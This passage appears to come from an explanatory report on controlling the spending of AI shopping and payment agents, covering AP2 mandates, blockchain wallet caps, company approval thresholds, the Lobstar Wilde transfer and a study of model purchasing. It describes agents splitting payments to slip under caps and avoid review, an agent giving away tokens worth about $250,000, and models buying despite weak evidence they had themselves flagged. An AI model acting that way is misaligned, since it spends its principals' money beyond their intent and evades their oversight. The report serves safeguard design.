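The final sale is harder to rule out, because none of the ten constraints in version 0.2 covers returns. Version 0.1 let an intent mandate include refundability among the user's criteria, and the sample order in version 0.2 still has a field for the return policy, which reads "30-day returns". Anyone can define a new constraint by giving it a unique name, a format and a rule for evaluating it, but a shop that did not recognise the constraint would have to treat it as failed. The runner would then be safe from final sales at that shop, but might be unable to buy anything there without coming back to approve the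 purchase.

"By Friday" leaves a similar gap. The execution date limits when the agent pays, so a pair bought on Friday evening may arrive the following week. If the runner meant delivery by Friday, the agent has written a valid constraint, but it limits the payment date instead of the delivery date.

The runner could in principle have caught the width problem on the trusted surface, but that screen shows content the agent drafted, and an open mandate lists each product by an ID and a title. In AP2's example, the title in the open mandate is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the shop's signed order adds "Women's 9". The mandate gives the size only in the product ID, which few shoppers would read closely. The shop's check compares IDs, not titles, so an agent that attached the title "wide fit" to the ID of a standard-width shoe would pass it.

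A careful shop might notice that two widths qualify and ask which one the runner wants. Version 0.1 discusses a similar case, in which a user has authorised two concert tickets and three kinds of seat meet the conditions. The merchant can bring the user back to choose, or it can sell the cheapest seats that qualify. According to the document, merchants are expected to weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers. A shop clearing final-sale stock has less reason to ask, since it won't have to accept a return.

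### The first version's liability table

Version 0.1 of the protocol included a table described as an outline of how liability could fall in six kinds of dispute. The table listed the evidence for each dispute but not who pays. It was a non-binding guide, since each payment network writes its own liability rules.

Two of the six cases concerned an agent that picks the wrong item. In the first, the agent chooses blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the final cart anyway. The signed cart shows the blue shoes, and this evidence would help the merchant because the user had a chance to object. In the second, the agent buys on its own and breaks the user's signed instructions, for instance by exceeding the budget. Evidence of the mismatch between the instructions and the purchase would help the user.

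The runner's case fits neither description. The runner never approved the final cart, so the shop has no signature for this particular pair, but the runner cannot claim a mismatch because the pair broke no signed instruction. The table had no row for a purchase that the user did not see but that met every limit, although this is the most distinctive risk of letting an agent buy alone.

The principles behind the table would not have helped the runner much either. They placed accountability in the vast majority of cases with a "real-world entity (user, merchant or issuer)", the issuer being the bank behind the card. The AI agent would be accountable only if it got an important decision wrong. Choosing the narrower shoe looks like such a decision, but the agent cannot compensate the runner, and the list of real-world entities did not include the agent's provider.

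The version 0.2 documentation has no such table. Its core specification excludes the details of dispute resolution and the rules for keeping and retrieving the evidence. According to the FAQ, a card network can compare the signed checkout mandate with the details of the dispute. Version 0.2 does make it easier to identify which company failed to check a purchase that broke a limit, because the merchant must check the products and the credential provider must check the amount. If the purchase met every limit, no check failed, and the network's rules and the law determine who bears the loss.

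### Proof of permission and proof of a good purchase

A valid signature on the runner's mandate proves that the holder of a particular key agreed to certain limits. The agent's signature, with the checks that follow, proves that the purchase fell within those limits. Wagman's objection that proof of permission is not proof of a good choice is stronger here, because the agent wrote the limits that the runner signed.

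*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) builds a procedure on this distinction. It is an individual draft that Ben Stone, of the company SwarmSync.AI, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft is a work in progress, not an IETF standard, and expires on 27 October 2026. It starts from the premise that proof of what an agent did does not prove that the agent satisfied its principal. Stone writes that cryptographic proof does not end disputes but "relocates them to spec interpretation".

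The draft sorts disputes into two classes. Cryptographic disputes are those that code can settle from the signed records, such as a broken signature, an expired authorisation or timestamps in an impossible order, and they never go to an arbitrator. Semantic disputes concern meaning, and include claims that the instructions were ambiguous, the goods arrived late or the quality was poor. One semantic claim, "fitness_for_purpose", covers a delivery that complies formally but does not suit the principal's purpose. This is close to a definition of an authorised but unwanted transaction.

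Stone's draft builds on AP2's first version and adds two things to make semantic disputes manageable. First, the principal signs an arbitration agreement in advance, naming the pool of arbitrators and the fees. Second, the order includes acceptance criteria, which are tests that software can run on whatever the seller delivers. The buyer normally has 72 hours to object to a small purchase, after which silence counts as approval. If the arbitrators miss their deadline, the buyer gets a refund.

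In Stone's worked example, a small business's agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon. The signed order specifies only "Portland" and contains no acceptance criteria. The arbitrator finds the order ambiguous and returns $175 to the buyer, leaving $75 for the seller. The buyer also forfeits half of a $25 filing fee, so the mistake costs the business $87.50. The agent's provider pays nothing, because only the two principals are parties under the draft. The draft lets the buyer argue that a permitted purchase was a bad one, but only against the seller, who may have done nothing wrong.

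The draft also separates the classes inconsistently. One of its tables lists a claim that the agent exceeded its authority as cryptographic, and another lists it as semantic. The acceptance criteria cause a bigger problem. If an order includes tests and the delivery passes all of them, the dispute is resolved automatically, but a dispute over an order without tests goes to arbitration. Read literally, this rule could leave a buyer who wrote tests for size and price but forgot width worse off than one who wrote none. The runner could not use the procedure anyway, because its first version covers only dealings between businesses in the United States.

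### What the designers can say in reply

AP2's designers say that a signature gives payment networks better evidence, not that it guarantees a good purchase. This evidence is useful because many disputes about money are about permission. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, lists the questions that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need answered: what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. AP2 sets out how companies express and share the user's consent. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, turns that consent into evidence that any of those companies can verify without relying on another company's private logs. It ties the user to a cryptographic key, records the limits, and shows each company only the part it needs.

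This evidence would settle many disputes. If the runner falsely claims never to have authorised the agent, the signed mandate is strong evidence against the claim. If the agent pays $139, the mandate shows that it had no permission to. If the shop sends a different pair from the one in its signed order, the order helps to prove it. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* predicts that mandates will reduce false disputes and help card issuers decide which payments to approve. That seems plausible, though it is a forecast rather than a measured result.

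Stone's own evidence gives the designers some support, because it suggests that bad choices within the rules are only one of several kinds of dispute. According to the draft, about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, arise from ambiguous specifications, and about 60% arise from something else. The figure is weak evidence, since the draft cites only Kleros's website for it, and cases there may look nothing like shopping disputes.

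A signature does not always settle whether the user gave permission. A thief who takes over the runner's account may be able to produce a valid signature, so under version 0.1, evidence of a takeover would come from login and signing data. The records also have to survive until the dispute. Under AP2, the shopping agent or the merchant may be able to supply the checkout mandate, but the protocol does not yet provide an automatic way to retrieve it.

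According to AP2, a manipulated agent may choose badly, but enforcing the constraints also keeps the worst case "strictly bounded". This is a real benefit for a single pair of shoes, because the runner can lose at most $119.99. The possible loss grows with the permission, so a mandate for one pair a month for a year, with the same cap on each pair, allows up to $1,439.88. Adding a total budget of $1,000 would stop the agent after eight pairs at $119.

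A runner who found the first pair too tight would presumably cancel the mandate, and AP2 recommends that agents notify users and let them manage active mandates. Some bad purchases are harder to notice. For example, an agent could renew a slightly overpriced insurance policy every month, within its limits, until the budget ran out.

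## Blockchain wallets: limits enforced by code

AP2's limits protect the user only if merchants and payment companies check them. A programmable blockchain wallet builds the check into the account that holds the money. A blockchain is a shared ledger maintained by many computers. An ordinary account on it usually has a single private key, a secret code used to sign transactions. Whoever holds that key can spend the whole balance, so an owner who gives it to an agent sets no limit on the agent's spending.

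In a programmable wallet, a smart contract (a program stored on the blockchain) controls the money. The owner keeps full control and gives the agent a separate, restricted key. Suppose a small design studio wants an agent to buy stock photos and computing time:

1. The studio registers the agent's key with the wallet, along with a cap on each payment, a list of allowed recipients and an expiry date.
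2. The agent finds something to buy and signs a payment request with its own key.
3. A relay service passes the request to the blockchain, where the wallet's code checks the signature and the limits.
4. If every check passes, the wallet pays. If one fails, no money moves.

MetaMask, a widely used crypto wallet, lets an agent act through a "session account" that holds no tokens and only requests and uses permissions. Someone who stole that account's key, or took control of the agent through a web page, could spend only what the permission still allowed. In an example from MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions*, the limit is 10 USDC a day (USDC is a token designed to stay worth one dollar).

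### What the main standards enforce

Wallets and apps from different developers need shared rules for these permissions. On Ethereum, the blockchain where much of this work happens, developers publish such rules as numbered standards called ERCs. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026) compares these standards and finds that many have similar names but do different jobs. Its author is developing another proposal in the same field. The table draws on that comparison and the standards' own texts.

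| Standard | What it does | Status, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-20 approvals | The token's own contract caps how much a named spender can take | In use |
| ERC-4337 | Runs the wallet's code before each operation; the wallet supplies the rules | In use |
| ERC-7715 | Lets an app ask a wallet for a limited permission, such as an allowance with an expiry date | Draft |
| ERC-7710 | Sends an agent's request through a contract that checks whether its permission is valid | Draft |
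| ERC-8196 | Requires a list of allowed contracts, a cap per transaction and an expiry date; a daily cap is optional | Final |
| ERC-8199 | Keeps the agent's wallet separate from the owner's | Draft |
| ERC-8226 | Applies caps per transaction and in total, expiry, revocation and freezes, for regulated assets | Draft |
| ERC-8273 | Requires a new authorisation for each operation | Draft |

Two of these standards cover permissions but do not themselves impose spending limits. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines how an app requests a permission but leaves enforcement to the wallet, and it acknowledges that users must trust the wallet's software. *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) defines how an agent uses a permission, but not which limits the permission contains. MetaMask's *Delegation* describes add-ons called caveat enforcers that supply those limits. An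 owner therefore cannot tell which limits apply just from knowing that a wallet supports ERC-7710.

Ethereum's ERC-8196 sets spending limits in wei, the smallest unit of ether, Ethereum's currency. A cap of 0.05 ether is worth $200 when ether trades at $4,000 and $300 at $6,000. Payments in other tokens raise a bigger problem. To send USDC, a wallet calls the USDC contract and puts the recipient and the amount in the attached data. A wallet that checked only the contract and the ether value against the policy would find an approved contract and a payment of zero, even if the data specified a transfer of $50,000 to a stranger. A well-built wallet would read the data too, but the standard does not explain how.

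A developer's test provides some evidence that the stricter designs work. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8226*, a draft by Rossi, Lo Buglio and colleagues, BlueCore Studio reported that it had built a token that follows the draft and tried it on an Ethereum test network. The agent's first transfer went through and increased its running total. The second exceeded the cap per transaction, so the token blocked it and the total stayed the same. The test involved only two transfers of test money, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how well it would withstand attackers.

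### How valid payments add up

Suppose the studio sets a limit of $200 per payment and $1,000 per day. The agent can make five payments of $200 every day, and over 30 days it can spend

5 × $200 × 30 = $30,000

without breaking a rule. If the studio adds a cap of $3,000 per month, an agent spending at this rate reaches it after three days. The cap prevents 90% of the possible loss, but it also prevents useful purchases for the other 27 days.

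| Limits | Most the agent can spend in 30 days | Cost to the studio |
|---|---:|---|
| $200 per payment | The whole balance | None |
| $200 per payment, $1,000 per day | $30,000 | No more than five full-size purchases a day |
| The same, plus $3,000 per month | $3,000 | Possibly no purchases after day three |
| $100 per day | $3,000 | No single purchase above $100 |

The first row matters because ERC-8196 makes the daily cap optional. An agent with a $200 limit per payment and no daily cap could spend $288,000 in a day by paying once a minute, if the wallet held that much.

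MetaMask's daily allowance resets at the start of each day, so an agent with a $1,000 limit could spend $1,000 just before the reset and another $1,000 just after. A cap on spending over the previous 24 hours would prevent this, but the wallet would have to record when each payment happened.

*SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists several ways valid transactions can exceed what an owner intended. An agent can repeat a payment, split a large one into smaller ones or time its payments to suit the rules. Several agents can also divide the spending so that each stays within its own limit. Some authorisation rules do limit cumulative spending, since the survey's own catalogue includes cumulative caps and ERC-8226 enforces one. The survey therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that authorisation rules do not capture cumulative spending. Its concern about purpose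 is better founded, because an owner grants a standing permission once and nobody reconsiders whether later payments still serve the reason for it.

A running total also has to include all the agent's payments. If the studio gives the agent separate $1,000 daily permissions in three wallets, the agent can spend $3,000 a day. A contributor to the discussion of *ERC-8312*, a draft standard for recording what agents have already used, notes that ERC-8226 can keep one total across several trading venues because every regulated transaction must go through the same registry. Ordinary shops and services have no such registry.

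Better error messages could make it easier for agents to split payments to stay under a cap. At first, ERC-8226's main check returned only yes or no, and BlueCore complained that a user could not tell an expired permission from a payment over the cap. The standard's developers agreed to add reasons, which will help people fix problems. But BlueCore lists retrying with a smaller amount among the possible responses to a refusal, and an agent that learns that $400 is over the cap might make two payments of $200. If the studio set the cap because it wanted to review anything expensive, the agent would have avoided that review while staying under the cap.

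### Who may change the rules

These caps protect the studio only if neither the agent nor someone who has stolen a key can raise them. ERC-8196 has functions for registering and revoking a policy but none for editing one, so an owner who wants a higher cap registers a new policy. The standard does not require a second person's approval or a delay for this. An owner who wants either has to add it, and there are three common ways to do this.

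The studio could require several signatures to change its spending rules, for instance from two of its three partners. A thief with one stolen key could not then raise a cap, and the partners could still change the rules if they lost one key, but not if they lost two. The arrangement also has to cover every route to the money. Ethereum lets an ordinary account borrow a smart contract's code, but whoever holds the account's original private key keeps full control and can bypass a two-signature rule in that code.

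The studio could instead impose a waiting period. A partner proposes a higher cap, the wallet publishes the proposal, and the cap rises a week later unless another partner cancels the change. Rossi and colleagues recommend a similar delay for the companies that check whether an owner may hold a regulated asset. They advise owners to choose a company whose software upgrades take effect only after a delay, which gives owners time to switch if they object. In both cases, the delay helps only if someone reads the proposed changes.

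Larger organisations can put changes to a vote. Cardano, whose constitution governs withdrawals from a shared treasury, gives each representative votes in proportion to the currency that holders have delegated to them. When this system began, a withdrawal needed 67% of the votes that counted, and a change to the constitution needed 75%. A committee also had to approve either one. The constitution is therefore entrenched, meaning that amending it is harder than spending money under it. A minority of just over 25% can stop a majority from loosening the rules, but also from correcting a mistake.

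Flaws in an Ethereum standard are easier to fix while it is still a draft. A reader of the ERC-8226 draft pointed out that after an owner revoked an agent's permission, somebody might be able to restore it by resubmitting the owner's old signature. The developers added a number that makes each signature usable only once. ERC-8196, however, is final, and its field "minVerificationScore" sets a maximum, so the wallet must reject an agent whose risk score is above it. A programmer who trusted the name could write the check backwards and admit only the risky agents. The name can no longer be changed, though a later standard can replace ERC-8196.

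An owner can avoid part of this trade-off by making rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen. For example, any partner in the studio could freeze the agent or lower a cap immediately, while raising a cap would take two signatures and a week. ERC-8226 has a version of this, which lets a platform or a regulator freeze an agent without the owner's consent. A freeze can still come slightly too late, because ERC-4337 checks a whole batch of requests before it carries out any of them. If an earlier request in the batch freezes the agent, a payment that has already passed the check can still go through. To prevent this, the wallet has to check again at the moment of payment.

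Some repairs, though, require loosening the rules. If a supplier's account is hacked and the supplier opens a new one, the studio can remove the old address at once but must wait a week to add the new one. The studio might accept a week's delay in paying a stock photo supplier, but probably not in paying its web host. The length of the delay should depend on how the damage a bad change could do compares with the harm from a week of missed payments.

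### A firm that removes its own limits

Signatures and delays work best against thieves and careless individuals. They are much less effective when everyone with authority wants looser rules, as in Donnat's example of the start-up whose agent trades shares. Under pressure from competitors, management removes the position limits and the requirement to refer large decisions to a human. It also connects the agent to platforms for derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) because it thinks trading only shares wastes the agent's abilities.

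Each change is reasonable from management's point of view, and some outside protection remains. Human signatories at the firm still have to take on the derivative positions, and the trading infrastructure may demand collateral. Then the law changes to let automated entities make binding commitments, and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, begin to accept positions directly from agents. The agent can now trade derivatives from start to finish, faster than people can supervise it. Management made only some of these changes, and nobody decided on the combination.

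Donnat calls the process a ratchet. The example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often firms behave like this, but the mechanism is plausible. A two-signature rule would not have helped if both signatories felt the same competitive pressure. A waiting period might have, if someone used it to compare the new limits with the original ones and not just with last month's. The second round of changes is harder to guard against, because conditions can change while an entrenched rule stays the same. Expiry dates help a little, since the firm must then renew the permission under the new conditions. Donnat proposes that the outside institutions respond to the agent's freedom, for example by requiring disclosure or slower clearing for agents that trade several kinds of asset without limits.

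### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 an agent with its own wallet gave away tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars by mistake. OpenAI employee Nik Pash had built the agent, Lobstar Wilde, and given it $50,000 in SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, its task was to turn this into $1 million, and Pash told it to make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a token named LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began sending small amounts to people who asked for help on X.

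One user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent tried to send about $300 in LOBSTAR but sent its entire holding, around 53 million tokens. SolanaFloor puts their value at the time at about $441,000, while ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* reports that they were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them and reached about $442,000 later, as the story spread. The lower figure matches the agent's post that it had given away a quarter of a million dollars.

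According to SolanaFloor, Pash said that an earlier session had crashed before the agent saved its working memory. After the restart, the agent still had its notes and personality, but had lost its memory of owning a large stock of LOBSTAR. It bought a few tokens to give away, checked its balance, and mistook the 52 million tokens there for the ones it had just bought. It then sent them all. No outsider appears to have confirmed this account, and some traders suspected a publicity stunt.

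The reports describe one instruction, to make no mistakes, which the model had to interpret. They mention no cap on payments, no list of allowed recipients and no human approval. This fits Pash's advice to developers, which was to work on agents' desires and personality instead of giving them guardrails. The only firm limit the reports describe was the wallet's balance, and Pash could no longer set that limit alone once strangers could add money.

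A cap of 100,000 LOBSTAR per payment would have blocked the transfer but allowed the intended gift. At $250,000 for 53 million tokens, the intended gift of $300 was about 64,000 tokens, and the agent sent more than 800 times that amount. The cap would not have depended on the agent's memory. Solana does not run Ethereum's standards, but developers can write the same kind of rule there. A list of allowed recipients would have been a poor choice, because the agent had a habit of giving money to strangers. Chloe (2026), writing for the crypto news site ChainCatcher, similarly concludes that something must stand between an agent's reasoning and the wallet that carries out its decisions.

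A cap of that kind would have worked because the mistake was in the size of the gift. It would not have stopped the agent from believing the story about the lobster, and 800 gifts of $300 to strangers with made-up stories would have cost nearly as much.

Pash's loss is harder to estimate. The tokens were a gift and did not come out of the original $50,000. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, because there were too few buyers for such a large amount. The publicity then brought in trading fees, which few owners could expect after a similar mistake, and SolanaFloor reports that the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend.

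### After a payment that nobody can reverse

Companies that process card payments can return the money after a dispute, but normally no company can reverse a completed blockchain transfer. The code that enforced the owner's limits can't reverse it either. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry that does not represent the OECD's official view, classes the Lobstar transfer as an AI incident partly because it was irreversible.

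The owner can still revoke the agent's permission, which protects whatever is left. The most direct way to recover the rest is to ask the recipient to return it. Many legal systems allow a claim for a payment made by mistake, but the owner has to find out who controls an anonymous address, possibly in another country, and hope that the money is still there. Some companies that issue tokens can freeze them at a particular address, but there is little time to arrange this if the recipient sells within 15 minutes.

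The owner might also have a claim against the company that supplied the agent or the wallet. The claim is likely to be stronger if the wallet let through a payment above the cap. Pash had built his agent himself, so he had no agent supplier to claim against. According to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), responsibility generally falls on users.

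Owners have better options before they pay. *SoK* describes a proposal called A402, in which a payment becomes final only when the seller releases the service. This would protect the studio from a seller that takes the money and delivers nothing. It suits digital services best, because software can confirm that a file or a computation has arrived. *SoK* also describes insurance schemes that examine the outcome afterwards and handle disputes.

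Neither the caps nor A402 would help the runner with the wrong-width shoes, since the shop delivered what the agent ordered. If the runner paid from a blockchain wallet and the sale was final, the runner would have no card issuer to ask for a refund, and the shop would have no obvious reason to give one.

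## Company purchasing agents: approval only above a threshold

Companies have long let junior staff spend small sums on their own and made them ask a manager about larger ones. Some designs for purchasing agents copy this arrangement. The agent makes routine purchases alone, within limits set in advance, and a person approves anything larger or more unusual. The company has to decide where to set the threshold, and what happens if it changes the threshold while the agent is in the middle of a deal.

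### A $3,800 invoice and a $50,000 one

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, work through an example with an invented firm called Acme. They work for ChainIT, the company behind the payment controls they describe, and they report no tests of the system. Acme's governing body lets Jane, the finance director, approve payments to vendors of up to $100,000. It also lets her give a purchasing agent a much narrower authority, which covers only approved cloud-services vendors. Together these rules create four bands:

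| Payment | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 to an approved cloud vendor, within $25,000 a month | The agent alone |
| Above $5,000, or to a new vendor, up to $25,000 | Jane |
| Above $25,000, up to $100,000 | Jane and a second approver |
| Above $100,000 | Neither the agent nor Jane has the authority |

(The two $25,000 figures are separate. One caps the agent's monthly total, and the other is the point at which Jane needs a second approver.)

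Acme's agent can handle a $3,800 invoice from an established vendor without anyone at the company having to do anything. The agent prepares the payment, and software computes a digest, a code that changes if the payee, bank account, amount or any other important detail changes. Ordinary code then checks the vendor and the amount against the agent's current authority. The system reserves $3,800 of the monthly allowance in a ledger and issues a credential that works once, for this payment only. Just before the money moves, the payment software recomputes the digest from the actual bank instruction and pays only if the two digests match.

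Setting the money aside first matters when requests arrive together. In the example, two $4,000 requests come in at once with $5,000 left for the month. If both read the balance before either paid, the company could spend $8,000. The ledger handles them one at a time, so the second fails. Cumulative caps need a shared ledger like this even more when a company runs many agents. In *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to order up to $50,000, together exceed a company limit of $250,000.

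The agent next drafts a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. It is not allowed to make this payment itself, so the request goes to Jane and a second approver, who must both approve the same digest. If somebody changes the vendor's bank account after Jane has approved, the digest changes and both must approve the new one. This guards against a common fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier and sends new bank details.

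### Why the exception does not raise the limit

After Jane and her colleague approve the $50,000 payment, the agent's own limit is still $5,000. The payment goes through on their authority, which comes from Acme's governing body, and the agent only does the paperwork. The next $50,000 proposal needs both approvals again, even if it comes from the same vendor.

Jane's approval of an invoice doesn't raise the agent's limit, because it is a judgement about that invoice alone and her reasons may not apply to the next one. If each approval did raise the limit, a vendor could loosen Acme's controls by getting a single large invoice past her on a busy day. Jane also can't deliberately raise the limit above $5,000, because the governing body allowed her to delegate only that much.

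The arrangement takes some of Jane's time. A $6,000 bill from a vendor Acme has used for years will reach her every month, and by the fourth or fifth month she may not read it closely. Acme could ask its governing body for a higher limit for that vendor alone, which would be better than having Jane approve the bill without checking it.

None of these controls checks whether Acme needs what it is paying for. If the $3,800 is for servers that nobody uses any more, the payment still goes out because the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit. Blackburn and colleagues list a related risk that remains even above the threshold, where a properly authorised person may approve an invoice after being deceived about its purpose. They also make the customer responsible for the rules it sets up and for how it uses the results, subject to the law and the contracts between the parties. This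 suggests that Acme would be responsible for the payment for unused servers.

### When the limit changes during a negotiation

The threshold an agent applies also has to be current when it commits the money. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives a hypothetical case. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. The negotiation with a seller's agent takes several days. During that time, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes a deal above the new limit.

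The example doesn't give a final price, so we will assume it was $16,000. If the agent had rechecked its limit just before committing, it would have found that the limit was $10,000 and stopped. Having the payment system check the limit would be safer still, because an agent that failed to check once could fail again.

Rechecking leaves a smaller version of the same gap, because systems often store a recent answer instead of asking afresh each time. Blackburn and colleagues express the limit on this as

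age of the stored answer ≤ the smaller of (limit for this level of risk, limit in the company's policy)

If an agent can rely on a spending-limit check up to one hour old, a $16,000 deal could still go through at 2:50 after a manager cut the limit at 2:00. High-risk payments, such as those that are large, irreversible or to a new payee, therefore require a live check. The agent in the marketplace relied on a check several days old, which any sensible maximum age would have ruled out.

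Confirmation before commitment is better than rechecking at catching a mistake in the limit itself. If the agent had shown the manager the final terms, the manager could have refused $16,000 even if nobody had yet corrected the limit in the system. Reid and colleagues also suggest that the two agents exchange a structured statement of the terms before they commit. This would expose a misunderstanding about quantity or delivery, but here both agents agreed on $16,000, so their statements would have matched. A person or software would still have had to compare the figure with the current limit.

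A cooling-off period is the only one of the three that helps after the agent has agreed to the deal. The company could cancel within, say, 48 hours if someone reviewed the purchase in that time. This mostly burdens the seller, who has to hold the servers for a buyer that may back out, so the marketplace would have to set the rule for everyone. Without a cooling-off period, the company has only the marketplace's dispute process, where the seller could argue that it dealt in good faith with an agent that appeared to have authority.

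Timing matters a great deal to the company's argument. If the agents had agreed on $16,000 on the first afternoon, before the manager noticed the error, the purchase would have been within the limit then in force. The company would have had the same unwanted servers but could not have argued that the purchase exceeded the limit.

### Delegation envelopes

A dollar threshold is one part of what Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an organisation has authorised in advance. Inside the envelope the agent acts alone, at the boundary it must ask, and outside it the agent must refer the matter to someone with authority or do nothing. In their notation,

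D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

A is the set of available actions, and an action a is inside the envelope D only if it passes all four tests. The action must fit the task (σ), and the agent must rely on acceptable evidence (ε), follow the permitted procedure (π), and have the institution's authority (ι). For Acme's invoice, these could mean that Acme ordered the service, the vendor's bank details are up to date, the money is set aside in the ledger, and the amount is under $5,000. The unused servers pass the fourth test but might fail the first, if someone has written that test down.

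Their own example is an agent that rebooks business trips. It may act alone on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200 and the seat data is less than 15 minutes old. Even then, it may only hold the fare and draft a message to the traveller. It should ask about an increase near the cap, and it must not buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval. The accompanying sample rules don't quite match this description, because they let the agent act on any increase up to $200 and escalate anything higher, with no range just below the cap in which it would ask.

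Often an agent can't be sure that an action passes all four tests. It may have to infer from an ambiguous email whether Acme really ordered the service. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second version of the envelope, in which the agent may act only if

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is the severity of the action, and α, the required confidence, never falls as severity rises. An agent might need to be 90% sure before renewing a $50 subscription and 99.5% sure before signing a $4,000 contract. (These percentages are only illustrations, since the paper sets none.)

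The envelope also has to cover combinations of actions. An organisation may let a person draft payments and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. Testing each step separately would miss a breach of this rule. The framework is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb note that an authorised action is one that fits the organisation's rules, which may themselves be bad.

### What a question is worth

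The required confidence still has to come from somewhere. One way to set it is to compare the benefit of asking about a purchase with the cost. An illustrative rule is to ask when

p × L × c > k

where p is the chance that the purchase is unwanted, L is the loss if it is, c is the chance that a reviewer would catch it, and k is the cost of asking. If a purchase has a 2% chance of being unwanted, would lose the company $300, and goes to a reviewer who catches 70% of bad purchases, asking is worth 0.02 × $300 × 0.70 = $4.20. If only $20 is at stake, asking is worth $0.28. A minute of an employee's time at $60 an hour costs $1, so the agent should ask about the first purchase and not the second. With these figures, the break-even loss is $1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.70), or about $71.

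The other terms can matter as much as the price:

| Purchase | Chance unwanted | Loss | Chance caught | Value of asking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $300, final sale | 2% | $300 | 70% | $4.20 |
| $20, final sale | 2% | $20 | 70% | $0.28 |
| $300, returnable for $8 postage | 2% | $8 | 70% | $0.11 |
| $300, final sale, unknown seller | 10% | $300 | 70% | $21.00 |
| $300, final sale, laxer reviewer | 2% | $300 | 39% | $2.34 |

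A company that requires approval for every purchase above $71 would waste its reviewer's time on the returnable item. It would also let through a $60 final-sale purchase from the unknown seller, where asking is worth $4.20. A price threshold works well only when the purchases below it are similar in other ways, as Acme's are because they all come from approved cloud vendors.

The same calculation shows when Acme's $5,000 limit makes sense. If asking Jane takes $10 of her time and she catches 70% of unwanted invoices, Acme should leave a $5,000 invoice to the agent only if fewer than about one in 350 is unwanted, or if it can usually get most of the money back. That may be true of cloud bills, but it would be risky to assume for a new office furniture supplier.

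The 70% catch rate is optimistic when an agent asks for approval only sometimes. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked about the lounge pass because of their own "ask" rule refused it only 39% of the time. The catch rate can also fall as requests increase. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which simulates tired reviewers, warns that approval fatigue compounds when one person answers for many agents. Taken literally, the rule means that a company with a careless reviewer should ask for approval less often, because each request is less useful. Giving the reviewer a better screen may be wiser.

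The rule leaves out some costs, such as a discount missed while the agent waits or a good purchase that a reviewer wrongly refuses. The hardest term to estimate is p, because the agent has to judge how likely it is that its principal doesn't want something the agent has just chosen.

### Preference and permission

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), a paper from ZOZO Research in Tokyo, tests whether an agent that knows its user's tastes can make that estimate well. In its opening example, which is close to the runner's shoes, an agent knows that a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and finds a discounted pair with a wide toe. The shopper would probably like the pair, but whether the agent should buy it without asking also depends on whether the listing gives enough information and whether the shop takes returns.

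The researchers built shopping cases from Amazon clothing reviews and Booking.com hotel reviews. In the first version of each case, the product suited the shopper, the listing answered the shopper's main concern, returns were possible, the price was normal and there was no rush. They then changed one thing at a time, for example by removing the information about fit or making the item a final sale. A few cases combined two or more problems.

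Fifteen people judged the cases. Each took the role of the shopper and chose the most that the agent was allowed to do: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. One person judged all 270 cases and the other fourteen judged 60 each, which gave 1,110 answers. The researchers gave the same cases to sixteen models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, under five standing instructions. The most cautious instruction told the agent to ask when in any doubt, and the most permissive told it "don't bother checking with me".

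Even when nothing was wrong, in 37 of 63 answers people did not let the agent buy automatically, and mostly wanted it to confirm first. They allowed automatic purchases more often for hotels (50% of answers) than for clothes (25%). When an item was a final sale, nearly everyone wanted the agent to confirm first.

The models behaved differently in several ways:

- **Taste.** Told that an item was a poor match for the shopper's taste, the models still bought it 89% of the time. Only 29% of the human answers allowed this.
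- **Missing evidence.** Under the most cautious instruction, every model held back almost every time the listing left the shopper's concern about clothing unresolved. Under the most permissive one, they held back 60% of the time on average. In 60% of the purchases they made on weak evidence, the model had itself reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting.
- **Final sale.** For clothes, the share of cases in which models held back fell from 92% under the most cautious instruction to 17% under the most permissive one.
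- **Price.** Under the three more permissive instructions, models bought 91% to 99% of the time whether the price was 12% or 90% of the shopper's stated limit. At 120% of the limit they almost never bought.

The price result is directly relevant to approval thresholds. The models followed the price limit very well, though it was only text in the prompt, but they mostly stopped treating price as a reason for care once it was under the limit. They differed most from the human annotators on final sales, where the annotators agreed with each other most.

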